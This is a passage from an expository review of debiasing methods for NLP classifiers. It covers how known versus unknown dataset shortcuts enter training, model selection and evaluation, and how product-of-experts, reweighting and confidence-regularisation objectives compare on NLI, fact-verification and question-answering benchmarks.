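# Known and unknown dataset bias in debiasing methods: weak models as substitutes for a known shortcut, and the fairness of comparisons

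## Dataset shortcuts and what it means to know one in advance

A classifier learns from labelled examples to assign one of a fixed set of labels to each input. Those examples sometimes contain a shortcut, which is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in the data the model should handle. An image classifier may take a monkey holding a guitar for a human, because guitars in its training images appear with people, not monkeys. Researchers call this dataset bias. The term does not mean social prejudice, although a feature such as gender can also serve as a shortcut. Debiasing methods change training so that the classifier relies less on the shortcut. Some require a description of the shortcut, while others infer it from the mistakes of a weak model.

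He, Zha and Wang (2019), in *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual*, treat dataset bias as a change between training and test. They split the input into a part $g$, whose relation to the label $y$ stays the same, and biased features $b$, whose relation to the label shifts:

$$p_{\text{train}}(y \mid g) = p_{\text{test}}(y \mid g), \qquad p_{\text{train}}(y \mid b) \neq p_{\text{test}}(y \mid b).$$

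They also assume that $g$ and $b$ are independent given $y$. On this account, the problem is the feature's association with a label, not the feature itself. The word "not" may be a shortcut, but deleting it from a sentence would destroy the meaning. Training data alone therefore cannot show which features will keep their relation to the label, since nobody has seen the test distribution yet. He and colleagues conclude that good performance under the shift is impossible without additional information. Every debiasing method therefore has to use outside knowledge or assumptions, and a fair comparison between methods depends on how much each one uses and where it introduces them.

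### Natural language inference and its two best-known shortcuts

Much of the research on this problem uses natural language inference (NLI). A model takes two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and assigns one of three labels: entailment if the premise makes the hypothesis true, contradiction if it makes the hypothesis false, and neutral if it does neither. The usual training set is the Multi-Genre NLI corpus (MNLI), which Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) presented in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*. It has about 433,000 pairs, 392,702 of them for training. The premises come from ten genres of American English, including government documents, fiction and telephone calls. Crowd workers wrote three hypotheses for each premise, one definitely correct, one possibly correct and one definitely incorrect. For example, a worker wrote the neutral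 hypothesis "I enjoy eating cheese too much to abstain from dairy" for the premise "I am a lacto-vegetarian".

The labels are mostly sound. When other workers relabelled the development and test pairs, 88.7% of individual labels matched the majority label. The shortcuts come from how people write when they have to produce many sentences quickly.

Negation is the easiest case to see, since a worker who needs a false sentence can simply negate something. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) give an example from SNLI, an earlier NLI corpus built on image captions. The premise describes a woman selling bamboo sticks on a loading dock, and the contradicting hypothesis reads "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks." To measure how well such cues predict the label, they trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses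 alone. It reached 53.9% on MNLI and 67.0% on SNLI, where always choosing the most frequent label gives about 35%. "Negation signals contradiction" is a simplification, though. Among the five words most closely tied to contradiction in MNLI, the most common occurs in only 7.6% of contradicting hypotheses. Other labels have their own cues, such as purpose clauses for neutral and generic words like "animal" for entailment.

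The other shortcut is word overlap. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, describe a model that predicts entailment whenever all the words of the hypothesis occur in the premise. The rule correctly predicts that "The judge was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the judge", but it wrongly predicts the same for the premise "The actor was paid by the judge". In the MNLI training set, they counted 2,158 pairs that support the rule and 261 that contradict it. Even those 261 are weak evidence against it, because 133 of them have a negation in the premise that the hypothesis lacks ("I don't care", "I care"), and a model can keep the overlap rule and learn an exception for negation.

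The 2,158 pairs are bias-aligned, meaning that following the shortcut gives the right label. The 261 are bias-conflicting, a term also used in *Learning from Failure* (2020), which describes a debiasing method that gives such examples more weight. Both terms only make sense relative to a particular shortcut. For example, the pair "I don't care" and "I care" conflicts with the overlap rule but fits the negation exception.

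An in-distribution test set is held-out data with the same shortcut as the training data, so a model that relies on the shortcut can score well on it. In an out-of-distribution (OOD) test set, the relation between shortcut and label differs from training. *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (2020) uses the term more broadly, for any split in which the joint distribution of inputs and labels changes. MNLI has a "matched" test set from the training genres and a "mismatched" one from new genres. Gururangan and colleagues' hypothesis-only classifier scored 52.3% on the mismatched set, barely below its score on the matched one. The new genres did not remove the shortcut, so both sets count as in-distribution for debiasing, where the narrower definition applies.

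### Test sets that break the shortcut

A challenge set is an OOD test set built to expose reliance on one shortcut. Five such sets recur in the debiasing literature.

HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) tests whether models rely on word overlap. McCoy and colleagues generated its 30,000 premise-hypothesis pairs from templates. Every word of each hypothesis occurs in its premise, but only half of the hypotheses follow from their premises. They tested four models trained on MNLI, including BERT, a pre-trained language model that researchers adapt to a task by further training. All four correctly labelled nearly all of the pairs in which the hypothesis follows from the premise but, in most cases, less than 10% of the rest.

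MNLI Hard targets the cues in the hypothesis. Gururangan and colleagues built it from the existing MNLI test data by running their hypothesis-only classifier and keeping the pairs it got wrong. DIIN, a strong NLI model of the time, scored 64.1% on this subset of the matched data and 87.6% on the remaining pairs.

FEVER-Symmetric does something similar for fact verification, where a model judges whether a piece of evidence supports or refutes a claim or gives too little information. In *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) found that a BERT model given only the claim reached 61.7% accuracy on the FEVER dataset, against a baseline of 33.3%. Phrases such as "did not" are associated with the label "refutes". For each of 239 claim-evidence pairs, they wrote a second claim and a second piece of evidence that state a contrary fact. They then matched each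 claim with both pieces of evidence, so that one supports it and the other refutes it. BERT's accuracy fell from 86.2% on ordinary development pairs to 58.3% on the generated ones. The set has two versions, and some later work, such as *Mind the Trade-off* (2020), reports results on both.

*PAWS* (Paraphrase Adversaries from Word Scrambling; Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019) tests whether paraphrase identification models rely on word overlap. The training data are Quora Question Pairs (QQP), where two questions with the same words usually mean the same thing. PAWS includes pairs made by swapping words, such as "Can a bad person become good?" and "Can a good person become bad?". BERT trained on QQP scored over 90% on QQP but 33% on PAWS pairs from the same source. Since 31.3% of those pairs are paraphrases, a model that always answered "paraphrase" would score about the same.

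VQA-CP is a dataset of questions about images. Its shortcut is to give the most common answer for each type of question, such as "tennis" for "what sport". Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017), in *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, re-split two existing datasets so that no combination of question type and answer occurs in both training and test data. The accuracy of SAN, a widely used model, dropped from 52.0% on the original split of one of them, VQA v2, to 25.0% on the new split.

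A gain means different things across the five test sets. On HANS and FEVER-Symmetric, the shortcut carries no information, and a model that follows it scores 50%. On MNLI Hard, the hypothesis-only classifier is wrong on every pair by construction, and on VQA-CP, the most common training answer is almost never right. On these two sets, a model could gain by systematically avoiding the shortcut's answer, without getting any better at the task. PAWS falls in between, with more than two thirds of its QQP pairs labelled non-paraphrases.

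Most of these results date from 2017 to 2022, and the language experiments rely largely on BERT and similar models. Researchers based the distinction between known and unknown bias on these results, but the accuracies are not estimates of how the language models of 2026 would perform. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that hypothesis-only classifiers also do well on three NLI datasets written by language models instead of crowd workers. These classifiers transfer better among those datasets than to SNLI, possibly because the language models produce similar patterns.

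### Known and unknown as a matter of degree

*Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases* (Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych, 2020) calls a bias unknown when the available information about its features is too imprecise for existing debiasing methods to identify the examples likely to contain it. A bias can therefore be unknown even when a researcher is quite sure that crowd workers left cues in a new dataset, because that alone is not enough to tell which examples to treat differently.

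There are several levels of knowledge between knowing a shortcut fully and not knowing it at all. The most precise level is an annotation of the shortcut on every example. CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, has labels for gender as well as hair colour, and models trained to recognise blond hair tend to use gender as a shortcut. Combining the two annotations gives four groups, so researchers call such annotations group labels. The rarest group, blond men, makes up 0.86% of the training images. Someone who suspects that word overlap is a shortcut can compute the overlap for every pair of texts without an annotator, and feed it to a hand-built biased model.

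He et al. tested a case where less is known about the shortcut. They planted a cheating cue in the hypotheses of SNLI, then used a classifier that reads the whole hypothesis to find the examples the cue had made easy. This requires knowing which sentence contains the shortcut, but not what the shortcut looks like. Utama et al. assumed even less. They assumed that a large pre-trained model learns simple surface patterns first, so a copy trained on a small sample (a weak learner) will rely mostly on shortcuts. This approach doesn't require a description of the shortcut, but it does assume that the shortcut is easy to learn.

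Annotation does not settle what it means to know the bias either. *An Investigation of Critical Issues in Bias Mitigation Techniques* (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2021) uses GQA-OOD, another dataset of questions about images, where the answers are unbalanced in many ways at once. The paper defines the shortcut variable in four different ways, which produce anywhere from 2 to 133,328 groups. The bias would count as known under each definition, but a method would receive different information from each.

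### Three points at which knowledge enters

Shrestha and colleagues sort methods by whether they have access to the shortcut variable during training. The terms known-bias method and unknown-bias method make the same distinction, where access can mean a description of the shortcut as well as labels for it. But researchers can also use their knowledge of the shortcut outside training.

| Point of entry | Form the knowledge takes | Use in Utama and colleagues' own method |
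|---|---|---|
| Training | Bias features or group labels | None; a copy of the model trained on a small sample takes their place |
| Model selection | A validation set that contains the shift | None; they tuned on training data only |
| Choice of test set | A challenge set for a shortcut that someone has already found | HANS, PAWS and FEVER-Symmetric |

Model selection is the choice of hyperparameters, stopping point and checkpoint. A method may use no knowledge of the shortcut in training and still benefit from such knowledge during model selection, if the researcher trains many versions and keeps the one that does best on shifted data. Shrestha and colleagues object that many papers tune on the test distribution this way, though developers often will not know that distribution in advance. They ask researchers to disclose this. They also note that *Learning from Failure*, whose method needs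 no shortcut labels in training, gives no details of model selection, so readers cannot check whether it was tuned this way.

Utama and colleagues were stricter, but their experiments show how hard it is to exclude prior knowledge entirely. They describe their setting as a simulation of missing information because the shortcuts in all three of their training sets were already documented. They also used hand-built overlap and hypothesis-only models to check that their weak learners had captured the intended shortcuts, which they concede in a footnote may seem to go against the spirit of the exercise. The check did not feed shortcut labels into training, so the method is still an unknown-bias method in the usual sense, but confidence that it works as intended rests partly on prior knowledge.

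The choice of test set is the least visible of the three, because it changes which improvements are counted but not the model or its settings. *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* observes that nearly all published methods evaluated on VQA-CP aim at high performance on its test set. HANS has a subtler effect. Rajaee, Yaghoobzadeh and Pilehvar (2022), in *Looking at the Overlooked*, define word overlap as the share of hypothesis words that also occur in the premise, so it ranges from 0 to 1, and HANS covers only the value 1.

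Rajaee and colleagues sorted SNLI pairs by word overlap, covering the full range, and tested models trained on MNLI. At full overlap, BERT classified 99.7% of entailment pairs correctly but only 13.3% of the others, which reflects the familiar shortcut of treating high overlap as a sign of entailment. When overlap was between 0.8 and 1, the gap was much smaller, with 92.9% correct on entailment pairs and 83.0% on the others. When overlap was above zero but below 0.2, the gap reversed, with 55.5% correct on entailment pairs and 96.7% on the others, because the model was using low overlap as a sign of non-entailment.

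One of the debiasing methods tested used a small language model, TinyBERT, as its weak learner, so its training included no description of word overlap. The method raised BERT's accuracy on the non-entailment half of HANS from 29.3% to 62.2%. At the low end of the scale, it did no better than ordinary training. The method made good progress against word-overlap bias as measured by HANS, but HANS covers only the part of that bias that its designers already had in mind.

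## Debiasing with a hand-built model of a known shortcut

Someone who knows what a shortcut looks like can build a small model that predicts from the shortcut alone. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, do this in the first of two stages, training a "bias-only model" on hand-picked features of the training examples. They then keep it fixed and train the main model in an ensemble with it, so that the loss depends on both models' combined predictions. Since the bias-only model already supplies whatever the shortcut can predict, the main model has little to gain from learning the shortcut. After training, they discard the bias-only model and test the main model alone.

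### What the biased model sees

Clark and colleagues look for features that correlate with the label in the training data but are "known to be uncorrelated or anticorrelated with the label on the test set". They assume that nobody can train on test examples, but their method still requires knowing how those examples will differ from the training data. In each of their five evaluations, the biased model matches the shift between training and test data.

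| Test data | What changes from training to test | Biased model |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI with a planted token | The token no longer indicates the label | Reads only the planted token |
| VQA-CP v2 | Each type of question has different common answers | Reads only the question type, one of 65 |
| HANS | All hypothesis words occur in the premise, whatever the label | Linear classifier on five word-overlap features |
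| Adversarial SQuAD | The passage contains an added sentence that resembles the question | Picks the sentence that shares the most distinctive words with the question |
| TriviaQA-CP | Questions ask about a kind of entity that no training question asked about | Reads tags that mark names as people, locations and so on |

The biased model can closely match how the test set was built. For VQA-CP, the biased model's only input is the question type, the same variable that defines the split. For Adversarial SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test, Clark and colleagues built one biased model that scores sentences by the words they share with the question, and another that does the same but ignores pronouns and numbers, because the test's added sentences never repeat a pronoun or number from the question. This refinement improved the results, and it seems hard to arrive at without knowing how the test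 set was made.

*Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual* presents a concurrent method, DRiFt (Debias by Residual Fitting), with a different way of choosing features. He and colleagues give the biased model too little information to do the task properly. If it still does well, they attribute its success to dataset bias. They built three such models for NLI:

- HYPO is a BERT classifier that reads only the hypothesis.
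- CBOW adds up the word vectors of each sentence, so it has no information about word order.
- HAND uses the words the two sentences share and do not share, their overall similarity, their difference in length and the presence of "not" or "n't".

On MNLI, these reached accuracies of 52.5%, 66.1% and 65.4%, compared with 35.4% for always choosing the most frequent label. Their criterion is defined without reference to a test set, but it is less precise. A bag of words carries a lot of real meaning, and He and colleagues acknowledge that shortcuts do not account for all of CBOW's accuracy.

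Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2019), in *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora*, train the biased model and the main model at the same time. This saves a training stage and lets the two models share components such as a sentence encoder. A shared encoder could absorb the shortcut, so the biased model's loss does not update it. The researchers state that a user must know the possible shortcuts in advance. Four features of their biased model for word overlap came from the heuristics that McCoy and colleagues described when they introduced HANS.

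### From biased predictions to a training loss

Let $p_k$ be the main model's probability for class $k$, $q_k$ the biased model's probability for it, and $y$ the correct label. Ordinary training minimises the cross-entropy loss, $-\log p_y$. The simplest use of the biased model is to weight each example by one minus the probability it gives the correct label:

$$L_{\text{reweight}} = -(1-q_y)\,\log p_y .$$

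An example that the shortcut solves then gets little weight. Clark and colleagues used this as a baseline. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues generalised it by raising the weight to a power, $(1-q_y)^{\gamma}$, and called the result debiased focal loss. Setting $\gamma=0$ gives ordinary cross-entropy, and $\gamma=1$ gives the reweighting above. They used $\gamma=2$ by default.

A product of experts (PoE) combines the two models' predictions instead of weighting the example. It multiplies their probabilities class by class, normalises the result and applies cross-entropy to it:

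$$\hat p_k = \frac{p_k\,q_k}{\sum_j p_j\,q_j}, \qquad L_{\text{PoE}} = -\log \hat p_y .$$

The justification for multiplying rests on the assumption that He and colleagues also make for DRiFt, that the biased features $b$ and the rest of the input $g$ are independent given the label. Then

$$
\begin{aligned}
p(y \mid g, b) &\propto p(y \mid g)\, p(b \mid y, g) && \text{(Bayes' rule, with } g \text{ held fixed)}\\
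&= p(y \mid g)\, p(b \mid y) && \text{(independence given } y)\\
&\propto p(y \mid g)\, \frac{p(y \mid b)}{p(y)} && \text{(Bayes' rule again).}
\end{aligned}
$$

The goal is a model of $p(y \mid g)$, but it usually can't be trained directly because the shortcut can't be removed from the input. The derivation shows how to train it indirectly. If the biased model supplies $p(y \mid b)$ and training fits the product of the two models to $p(y \mid g, b)$, the main model has to supply the remaining factor. Clark and colleagues leave out the division by $p(y)$ because the classes in MNLI are equally frequent, their question-answering models cannot easily learn a class prior, and they want the prior removed for VQA-CP.

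DRiFt has the same objective in a different form. It adds the two models' scores before converting them to probabilities, which amounts to multiplying the probabilities. The loss for one example then separates into

$$L_{\text{PoE}} = -\log p_y + \log \sum_k p_k\,q_k - \log q_y .$$

The first term is ordinary cross-entropy. The middle term grows as the main model puts its probability on the same classes as the biased model, and the last term does not depend on the main model. PoE is therefore ordinary training with a penalty for matching the shortcut's predictions.

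Independence given the label is a strong assumption. In some examples, other parts of the input may indicate that the shortcut is unreliable, and for those Clark and colleagues let the main model reduce the biased model's influence. Their learned-mixin objective raises the biased model's probabilities to a power $t(x)$ that depends on the input:

$$\hat p_k \propto p_k\,q_k^{\,t(x)}, \qquad t(x) = \log\!\left(1+e^{\,w\cdot h(x)}\right).$$

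Here $h(x)$ is the main model's last hidden layer and $w$ is a vector learned together with the other parameters. With $t=1$ this is PoE, and with $t=0$ the biased model has no effect. The formula keeps $t$ from going negative, so the main model cannot reverse the shortcut. But it can learn the shortcut itself and set $t$ close to zero, which would defeat the purpose. Clark and colleagues observed this on some datasets and added a penalty on the entropy of the biased component:

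$$R = \lambda\, H\!\left(\text{softmax}\big(t(x)\log q\big)\right).$$

Setting $t=0$ makes all classes equally likely, which maximizes entropy, so the entropy penalty keeps the biased model involved. The penalty's strength $\lambda$ was chosen using information from the test set, which was not used for the other objectives.

All of these objectives reduce what the main model learns from examples the shortcut solves. In *Mind the Trade-off*, Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych kept those examples and changed their labels instead. Their method, confidence regularisation, starts by training a teacher, a model identical to the main model, in the ordinary way. The teacher's probabilities $\tau_k$ then become softer targets, in proportion to how well the shortcut does:

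$$s_k = \frac{\tau_k^{\,1-q_y}}{\sum_j \tau_j^{\,1-q_y}}, \qquad L_{\text{conf}} = -\sum_k s_k \log p_k .$$

When $q_y$ is close to 0, the target is the teacher's own prediction. As $q_y$ approaches 1, the target approaches equal probabilities for all classes, so the main model still trains on the example, but towards an uncertain answer. The method has nothing to tune, which is useful when no shifted validation data exist.

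Papers do not always use these names consistently. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (Mathew, 2026) uses the name product of experts for a form of reweighting that divides by the biased model's highest class probability, rather than for a product of two predictions. This reweighting gives low weight to any example on which the biased model is confident, including its confident mistakes, which are the examples PoE relies on most.

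### The gradients in a worked example

The objectives are easier to compare through their gradients, which describe how strongly one example changes the main model's scores. For the score (logit) of class $k$, the gradient of ordinary cross-entropy is $p_k - \mathbb{1}[k=y]$, where $\mathbb{1}[k=y]$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. PoE replaces $p_k$ with the combined probability $\hat p_k$. Reweighting multiplies the ordinary gradient by $1-q_y$.

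Suppose an untrained main model gives each of the three possible labels for an NLI pair a probability of 1/3. The table lists the size of the gradient that pushes the correct label's logit up. The calculation for confidence regularisation also assumes a teacher that gives the correct label 0.9 and the other two 0.05 each.

| Objective | Biased model gives the correct label 0.9 | 1/3 | 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
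| Cross-entropy | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Product of experts | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| Reweighting | 0.07 | 0.44 | 0.63 |
| Debiased focal loss ($\gamma=2$) | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Confidence regularisation | 0.07 | 0.44 | 0.55 |

The three columns correspond to three regimes that *Learning from Others' Mistakes* (Sanh, Wolf and colleagues, 2020) derives for PoE with two classes. If $m$ is the main model's logit for the correct class and $w$ is the biased model's, the gradient of the loss with respect to $m$ is $\sigma(m+w)-1$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The biased model only shifts the point at which the main model stops learning from an example.

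When the biased model is certain and correct, $w$ is large and the gradient vanishes early. When it is uncertain, $w=0$ and training proceeds as usual. When it is certain and wrong, the main model has to outweigh the biased model's error, so it keeps learning even after it classifies the example correctly. For example, with $w=-5$, the gradient at $m=5$ is 0.5, compared with 0.007 under ordinary training. Sanh and colleagues used a trained biased model to confirm that MNLI contains many examples of all three kinds. The examples where the biased model is certain and wrong matter most, because the shortcut predicts the wrong label for them.

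At the start of training, PoE's gradient on the correct logit is 1.5 times that of reweighting for every example, so both methods give each example the same relative importance. They differ in how they treat the wrong labels. Suppose the biased model gives 0.05 to the correct label, 0.90 to one wrong label and 0.05 to the other. PoE pushes the first wrong label down by 0.90 and the second by only 0.05. Reweighting pushes both down by 0.32, because it uses a single weight per example, which doesn't depend on how the biased model divides probability between the wrong labels.

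The objectives also diverge as the main model improves. Once it gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 and the others 0.05 each, the gradient on this example has fallen to just under 0.10 with reweighting but is still 0.51 with PoE. Confidence regularisation stops raising the correct label's probability at a target, which is only 0.40 in the first column, and the gradient reverses if the main model exceeds it.

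### Accurate probabilities matter

The biased model has to do more than pick the shortcut's label, since PoE uses its probabilities. Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty Calibration for Ensemble-Based Debiasing Methods*, show that the best possible main model under PoE has probabilities proportional to

$$\frac{p(y \mid x)}{q_y(x)},$$

where $p(y \mid x)$ is the true distribution of the label in the training data, given the whole input. If $q$ equals $p(y \mid b)$, the division removes the shortcut exactly, under the independence assumption and with equally frequent classes. If $q$ is too confident, the division removes too much. The learned-mixin objective has no such guarantee, because the exponent $t(x)$ changes $q$ during training.

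Suppose labels A and B are equally common, an input is 80% likely to have label A, and the shortcut alone would make A 70% likely. If the biased model correctly gives A 0.7, the main model's scores are 0.8/0.7 for A and 0.2/0.3 for B, so it still predicts A. If the biased model gives A 0.9 instead, the scores are 0.8/0.9 and 0.2/0.1, and the main model predicts B. Xiong and colleagues prove that, for two classes, this reversal happens exactly when the biased model's probability for the more likely label exceeds that label's true probability given the whole input, which is 0.8 here. Overconfidence can therefore reduce accuracy on the original test set as well as the shifted one.

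They examined an overlap model for MNLI, with the same features as Clark and colleagues' model, and a claim-only model for fact verification. Neither was well calibrated, meaning that its probabilities did not match how often the labels occurred. Calibrating the models before the ensemble improved out-of-distribution accuracy on both tasks. Describing the shortcut correctly is therefore not enough, because two biased models with identical features can affect the main model differently.

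### Tests with planted shortcuts

Clark and colleagues planted shortcuts in MNLI to see how each objective behaves when the shortcut is fully known. They added a token to the start of each hypothesis and gave the biased model only that token. The main model was a recurrent network that compares the two sentences. There were three versions:

- In Indicator, the token names the correct label 80% of the time.
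- In Excluder, it names the correct label only 3% of the time, so it rules out one of the three labels.
- In Dependent, a second token at the end of the hypothesis shows whether the first is useful. In 80% of examples the end token is "0" and the first token names the correct label with 90% probability. In the rest, the end token is "1" and the first token is random.

Each cell below gives accuracy with the first token randomised, then accuracy with the shortcut intact. The last row shows a model trained on randomised tokens from the start, which is an upper bound for the first number.

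| Objective | Indicator | Excluder | Dependent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 69.4 / 86.5 | 68.1 / 83.6 | 63.2 / 87.9 |
| Reweighting | 75.4 / 82.7 | 70.4 / 83.3 | 69.8 / 85.5 |
| Product of experts | 76.3 / 81.3 | 77.3 / 80.4 | 71.9 / 85.0 |
| Learned-mixin | 76.3 / 81.4 | 77.8 / 78.9 | 75.8 / 77.7 |
| Learned-mixin with entropy penalty | 76.8 / 77.7 | 77.9 / 78.6 | 75.8 / 76.7 |
| Training without the shortcut | 78.9 / 78.9 | 78.9 / 78.9 | 78.9 / 78.9 |

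All the objectives work on Indicator, but reweighting helps little on Excluder. The biased model for Excluder can rule out one label but cannot choose between the other two, so it gives the correct label a probability of about 0.5 on nearly every example. Reweighting therefore gives nearly every example about the same weight, and training changes little.

Better optimisation would not solve this. With weights of $1-q_y$, the best prediction for an input is proportional to $p(k \mid x)(1-q_k)$. If the sentences themselves gave no information, the biased model's probabilities of 0.485, 0.485 and 0.03 would become roughly 0.47, 0.47 and 0.06, so the main model would still exclude the same label. PoE would give each label 1/3. Clark and colleagues conclude more generally that reweighting needs at least some examples without the shortcut to learn from.

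PoE has trouble with Dependent because the end token breaks the independence assumption. The main model reads both tokens, but the biased model reads only the first, so it makes a confident prediction even when the end token is "1" and the first token is random. During training, the main model learns to cancel that prediction by lowering its own probability for the label the first token indicates.

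The main model retains the correction at test time, when the biased model is no longer used. In these examples it gave the named label an average probability of 22.5%, whereas an unbiased model would give it 33%. Learned-mixin avoided this error, with an average of 34.5%. Its exponent $t$ was nearly zero where the token was random and about 1.9 elsewhere, so it had learned when to leave out the biased model.

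The second figure in each cell helps to interpret the in-distribution losses that known-bias methods usually incur. On Indicator, ordinary training scores 86.5% with the shortcut intact, but a model that never learned the shortcut scores only 78.9%. A perfectly debiased model would therefore lose 7.6 points on the original distribution, and only a larger drop would mean that the method had damaged the main model in some other way. In real datasets, nobody knows how much of the loss comes from removing the shortcut.

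He and colleagues planted a cue in SNLI by writing a label at the start of the hypothesis. Their biased model for this cue was HYPO, which sees only the hypothesis, so their knowledge of the shortcut was less precise. When 90% of the training examples contained a correct cue, ordinary training lost about 20 points on test data with random cues, while DRiFt lost at most about 5.

However, DRiFt had lower accuracy when there was no planted cue, because HYPO also learns legitimate information from the hypothesis and the main model then fails to learn all of it. A biased model that used only the cue would avoid this problem. When every training example contains a correct cue, knowing the shortcut does not help, because the biased model is always right and the main model receives no gradient. The only remedy is additional data or other information.

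### Gains and costs in question answering

The same objectives gave larger and less uniform gains on existing datasets. The table shows Clark and colleagues' results for three tests, with in-distribution scores where they report them. The Adversarial SQuAD figures are F1 scores, which give credit for partly correct answers. They are for models debiased with the biased model that ignores pronouns and numbers, tested on AddSent, one of the test's two versions. Clark and colleagues made TriviaQA-CP by removing all questions about locations from the training data and testing on them. Its scores are percentages of exactly correct answers.

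| Objective | VQA-CP v2 | Adversarial SQuAD | SQuAD (in-distribution) | TriviaQA-CP, locations | TriviaQA (in-distribution) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 39.2 | 42.5 | 80.6 | 41.2 | 59.3 |
| Reweighting | 40.1 | 41.6 | 80.6 | 40.1 | 59.2 |
| Product of experts | 39.9 | 47.2 | 78.6 | 44.4 | 60.0 |
| Learned-mixin | 48.7 | 42.3 | 80.4 | 41.2 | 61.6 |
| Learned-mixin with entropy penalty | 52.1 | 51.8 | 75.9 | 47.8 | 57.7 |

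On VQA-CP, PoE barely improved on ordinary training, while learned-mixin improved on it by 9.5 points without any tuned penalty and by another 3.4 points with the penalty. The two best earlier methods that Clark and colleagues compared against had reached 41.2% and 42.3%. The exponent $t$ was again higher where the biased model was more reliable. For questions that begin "Is this a", the biased model answers "no". The main model set $t$ to 4.65 for "Is this a black bear?", where "no" is right, and to 0.00 for "Is this a photo or painting?", where "no" cannot be right. Clark and colleagues don't report accuracy on an ordinary split of the same data, so it is unknown whether these gains came with lower accuracy there.

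The two reading-comprehension tests show the opposite pattern. Without the penalty, learned-mixin did no better than ordinary training, because the main model learned to keep $t$ close to zero (0.13 on average for Adversarial SQuAD). With the penalty, $t$ rose to about 5 and the score on Adversarial SQuAD rose by 9.3 points, while the score on ordinary SQuAD fell by 4.7. PoE needed no tuning, and it gained 4.6 points on Adversarial SQuAD and lost 2.0 on ordinary SQuAD. So about half of the largest gain on Adversarial SQuAD depends on a setting chosen with knowledge of the test set.

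The choice of biased model mattered too. With the version that kept pronouns and numbers, the penalised method scored 48.3 instead of 51.8, and its in-distribution score was also lower, at 74.1.

The loss was smallest on TriviaQA-CP, with a gain of 6.5 points on locations and a loss of 1.5. In a second version, where questions about people were missing from training, the gain was 4.7 points and the loss 0.4. Clark and colleagues suspect that the main model has difficulty distinguishing people from organisations and other names, so it never learned a strong tendency to avoid people as answers.

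No objective was best everywhere. Reweighting did little for question answering, yet it beat every ensemble on HANS when the main model was BERT.

### Where the in-distribution losses come from

Each loss comes partly from giving up a useful shortcut and partly from learning less. If the biased model solves an example, the main model receives almost no gradient from it, even though it could also learn something general from that example. Clark and colleagues point out that this effectively shrinks the training set. Ideally, a method would force the main model to solve such examples in another way, but an ensemble only removes the incentive to solve them.

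DRiFt's results show that the breadth of the biased model affects the main model's accuracy. BERT reached 84.5% on MNLI with ordinary training, 84.3% with HYPO as the biased model, 82.1% with CBOW and 81.7% with HAND. The drop was far larger for the Decomposable Attention model, a weaker main model that compares individual words and has no information about their order. Its accuracy fell from 72.2% to 56.3% with CBOW. It is close to a bag of words itself, so it had little left to learn beyond what CBOW already captured.

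Deleting every example that the biased model solved was worse still, and BERT scored 54.9% when CBOW was the biased model. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues found a similar dependence on the main model. On SNLI, debiased focal loss lowered BERT's score by one point and that of InferSent, an older sentence encoder, by almost eleven.

*Mind the Trade-off* put the biased model back into a PoE ensemble at test time. In-distribution accuracy returned to BERT's original level, but the poor performance on HANS returned too. The accuracy lost to debiasing was therefore largely on examples that the shortcut solves.

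Their own method, confidence regularisation, was meant to avoid that loss. With a hypothesis-only biased model, it preserved accuracy on MNLI, scoring 84.6% compared with 84.3% for ordinary BERT, 83.5% for PoE and 80.5% for learned-mixin. On MNLI Hard, though, it gained only 1.5 points over ordinary BERT, half of PoE's 3.0-point gain. The comparison somewhat disadvantages learned-mixin, because they had no shifted data for tuning its penalty and left it at the default.

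Paraphrase identification showed the limits of this compromise. The biased overlap model gave the correct label a probability above 0.8 on 53% of the QQP training pairs, compared with 12% for MNLI. Most of the softened targets in QQP were close to uniform, which left the main model little to learn from. On PAWS, accuracy on pairs that are not paraphrases rose from 9.8% to 19.8% with confidence regularisation and to 49.9% with PoE. Accuracy on true paraphrases fell from 96.9% to 91.0% with confidence regularisation and to 71.0% with PoE. PoE mostly moved the main model's errors from one label to the other, and confidence regularisation moved fewer of them.

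### More than one known shortcut

A hand-built biased model covers only the shortcut it was designed for. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues trained BERT on MNLI with a hypothesis-only biased model, which raised accuracy on their version of MNLI Hard from 77.6% to 79.2% but did not improve performance on HANS. When they used an overlap model instead, accuracy on MNLI Hard rose by only 0.4 points.

To cover both shortcuts, they multiplied the main model's probabilities by those of both biased models. They kept the biased models separate so that neither could learn relations between the two sets of features. The main model then scored 78.6% on MNLI Hard and kept its gain on HANS. But each additional shortcut needs another biased model, and somebody has to discover the shortcut first.

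They also tested whether removing the hypothesis cues helps beyond the challenge sets, by training BERT on SNLI and evaluating it on twelve other test sets, two of them from MNLI. Both PoE and debiased focal loss improved accuracy on all ten sets outside MNLI, by 0.2 to 3.8 points. Neither helped on MNLI, which has much the same cues as SNLI. The targets contain the cues to different degrees, so the right amount of debiasing depends on where the model will be used, even when the shortcut is known. For this experiment, they therefore adjusted the strength of debiasing on development data from each target.

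## Under-trained models as a substitute for the known shortcut

Utama and colleagues replaced the hand-built biased model with a copy of the main model trained on very little data. They kept the training objectives, so $q_k$ is still the biased model's probability for class $k$, but nobody designs the features used to compute it. The copy receives the whole example, as the main model does, so if it relies on a shortcut, it must be because it learns the shortcut before the task.

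### Shortcuts first, the task later

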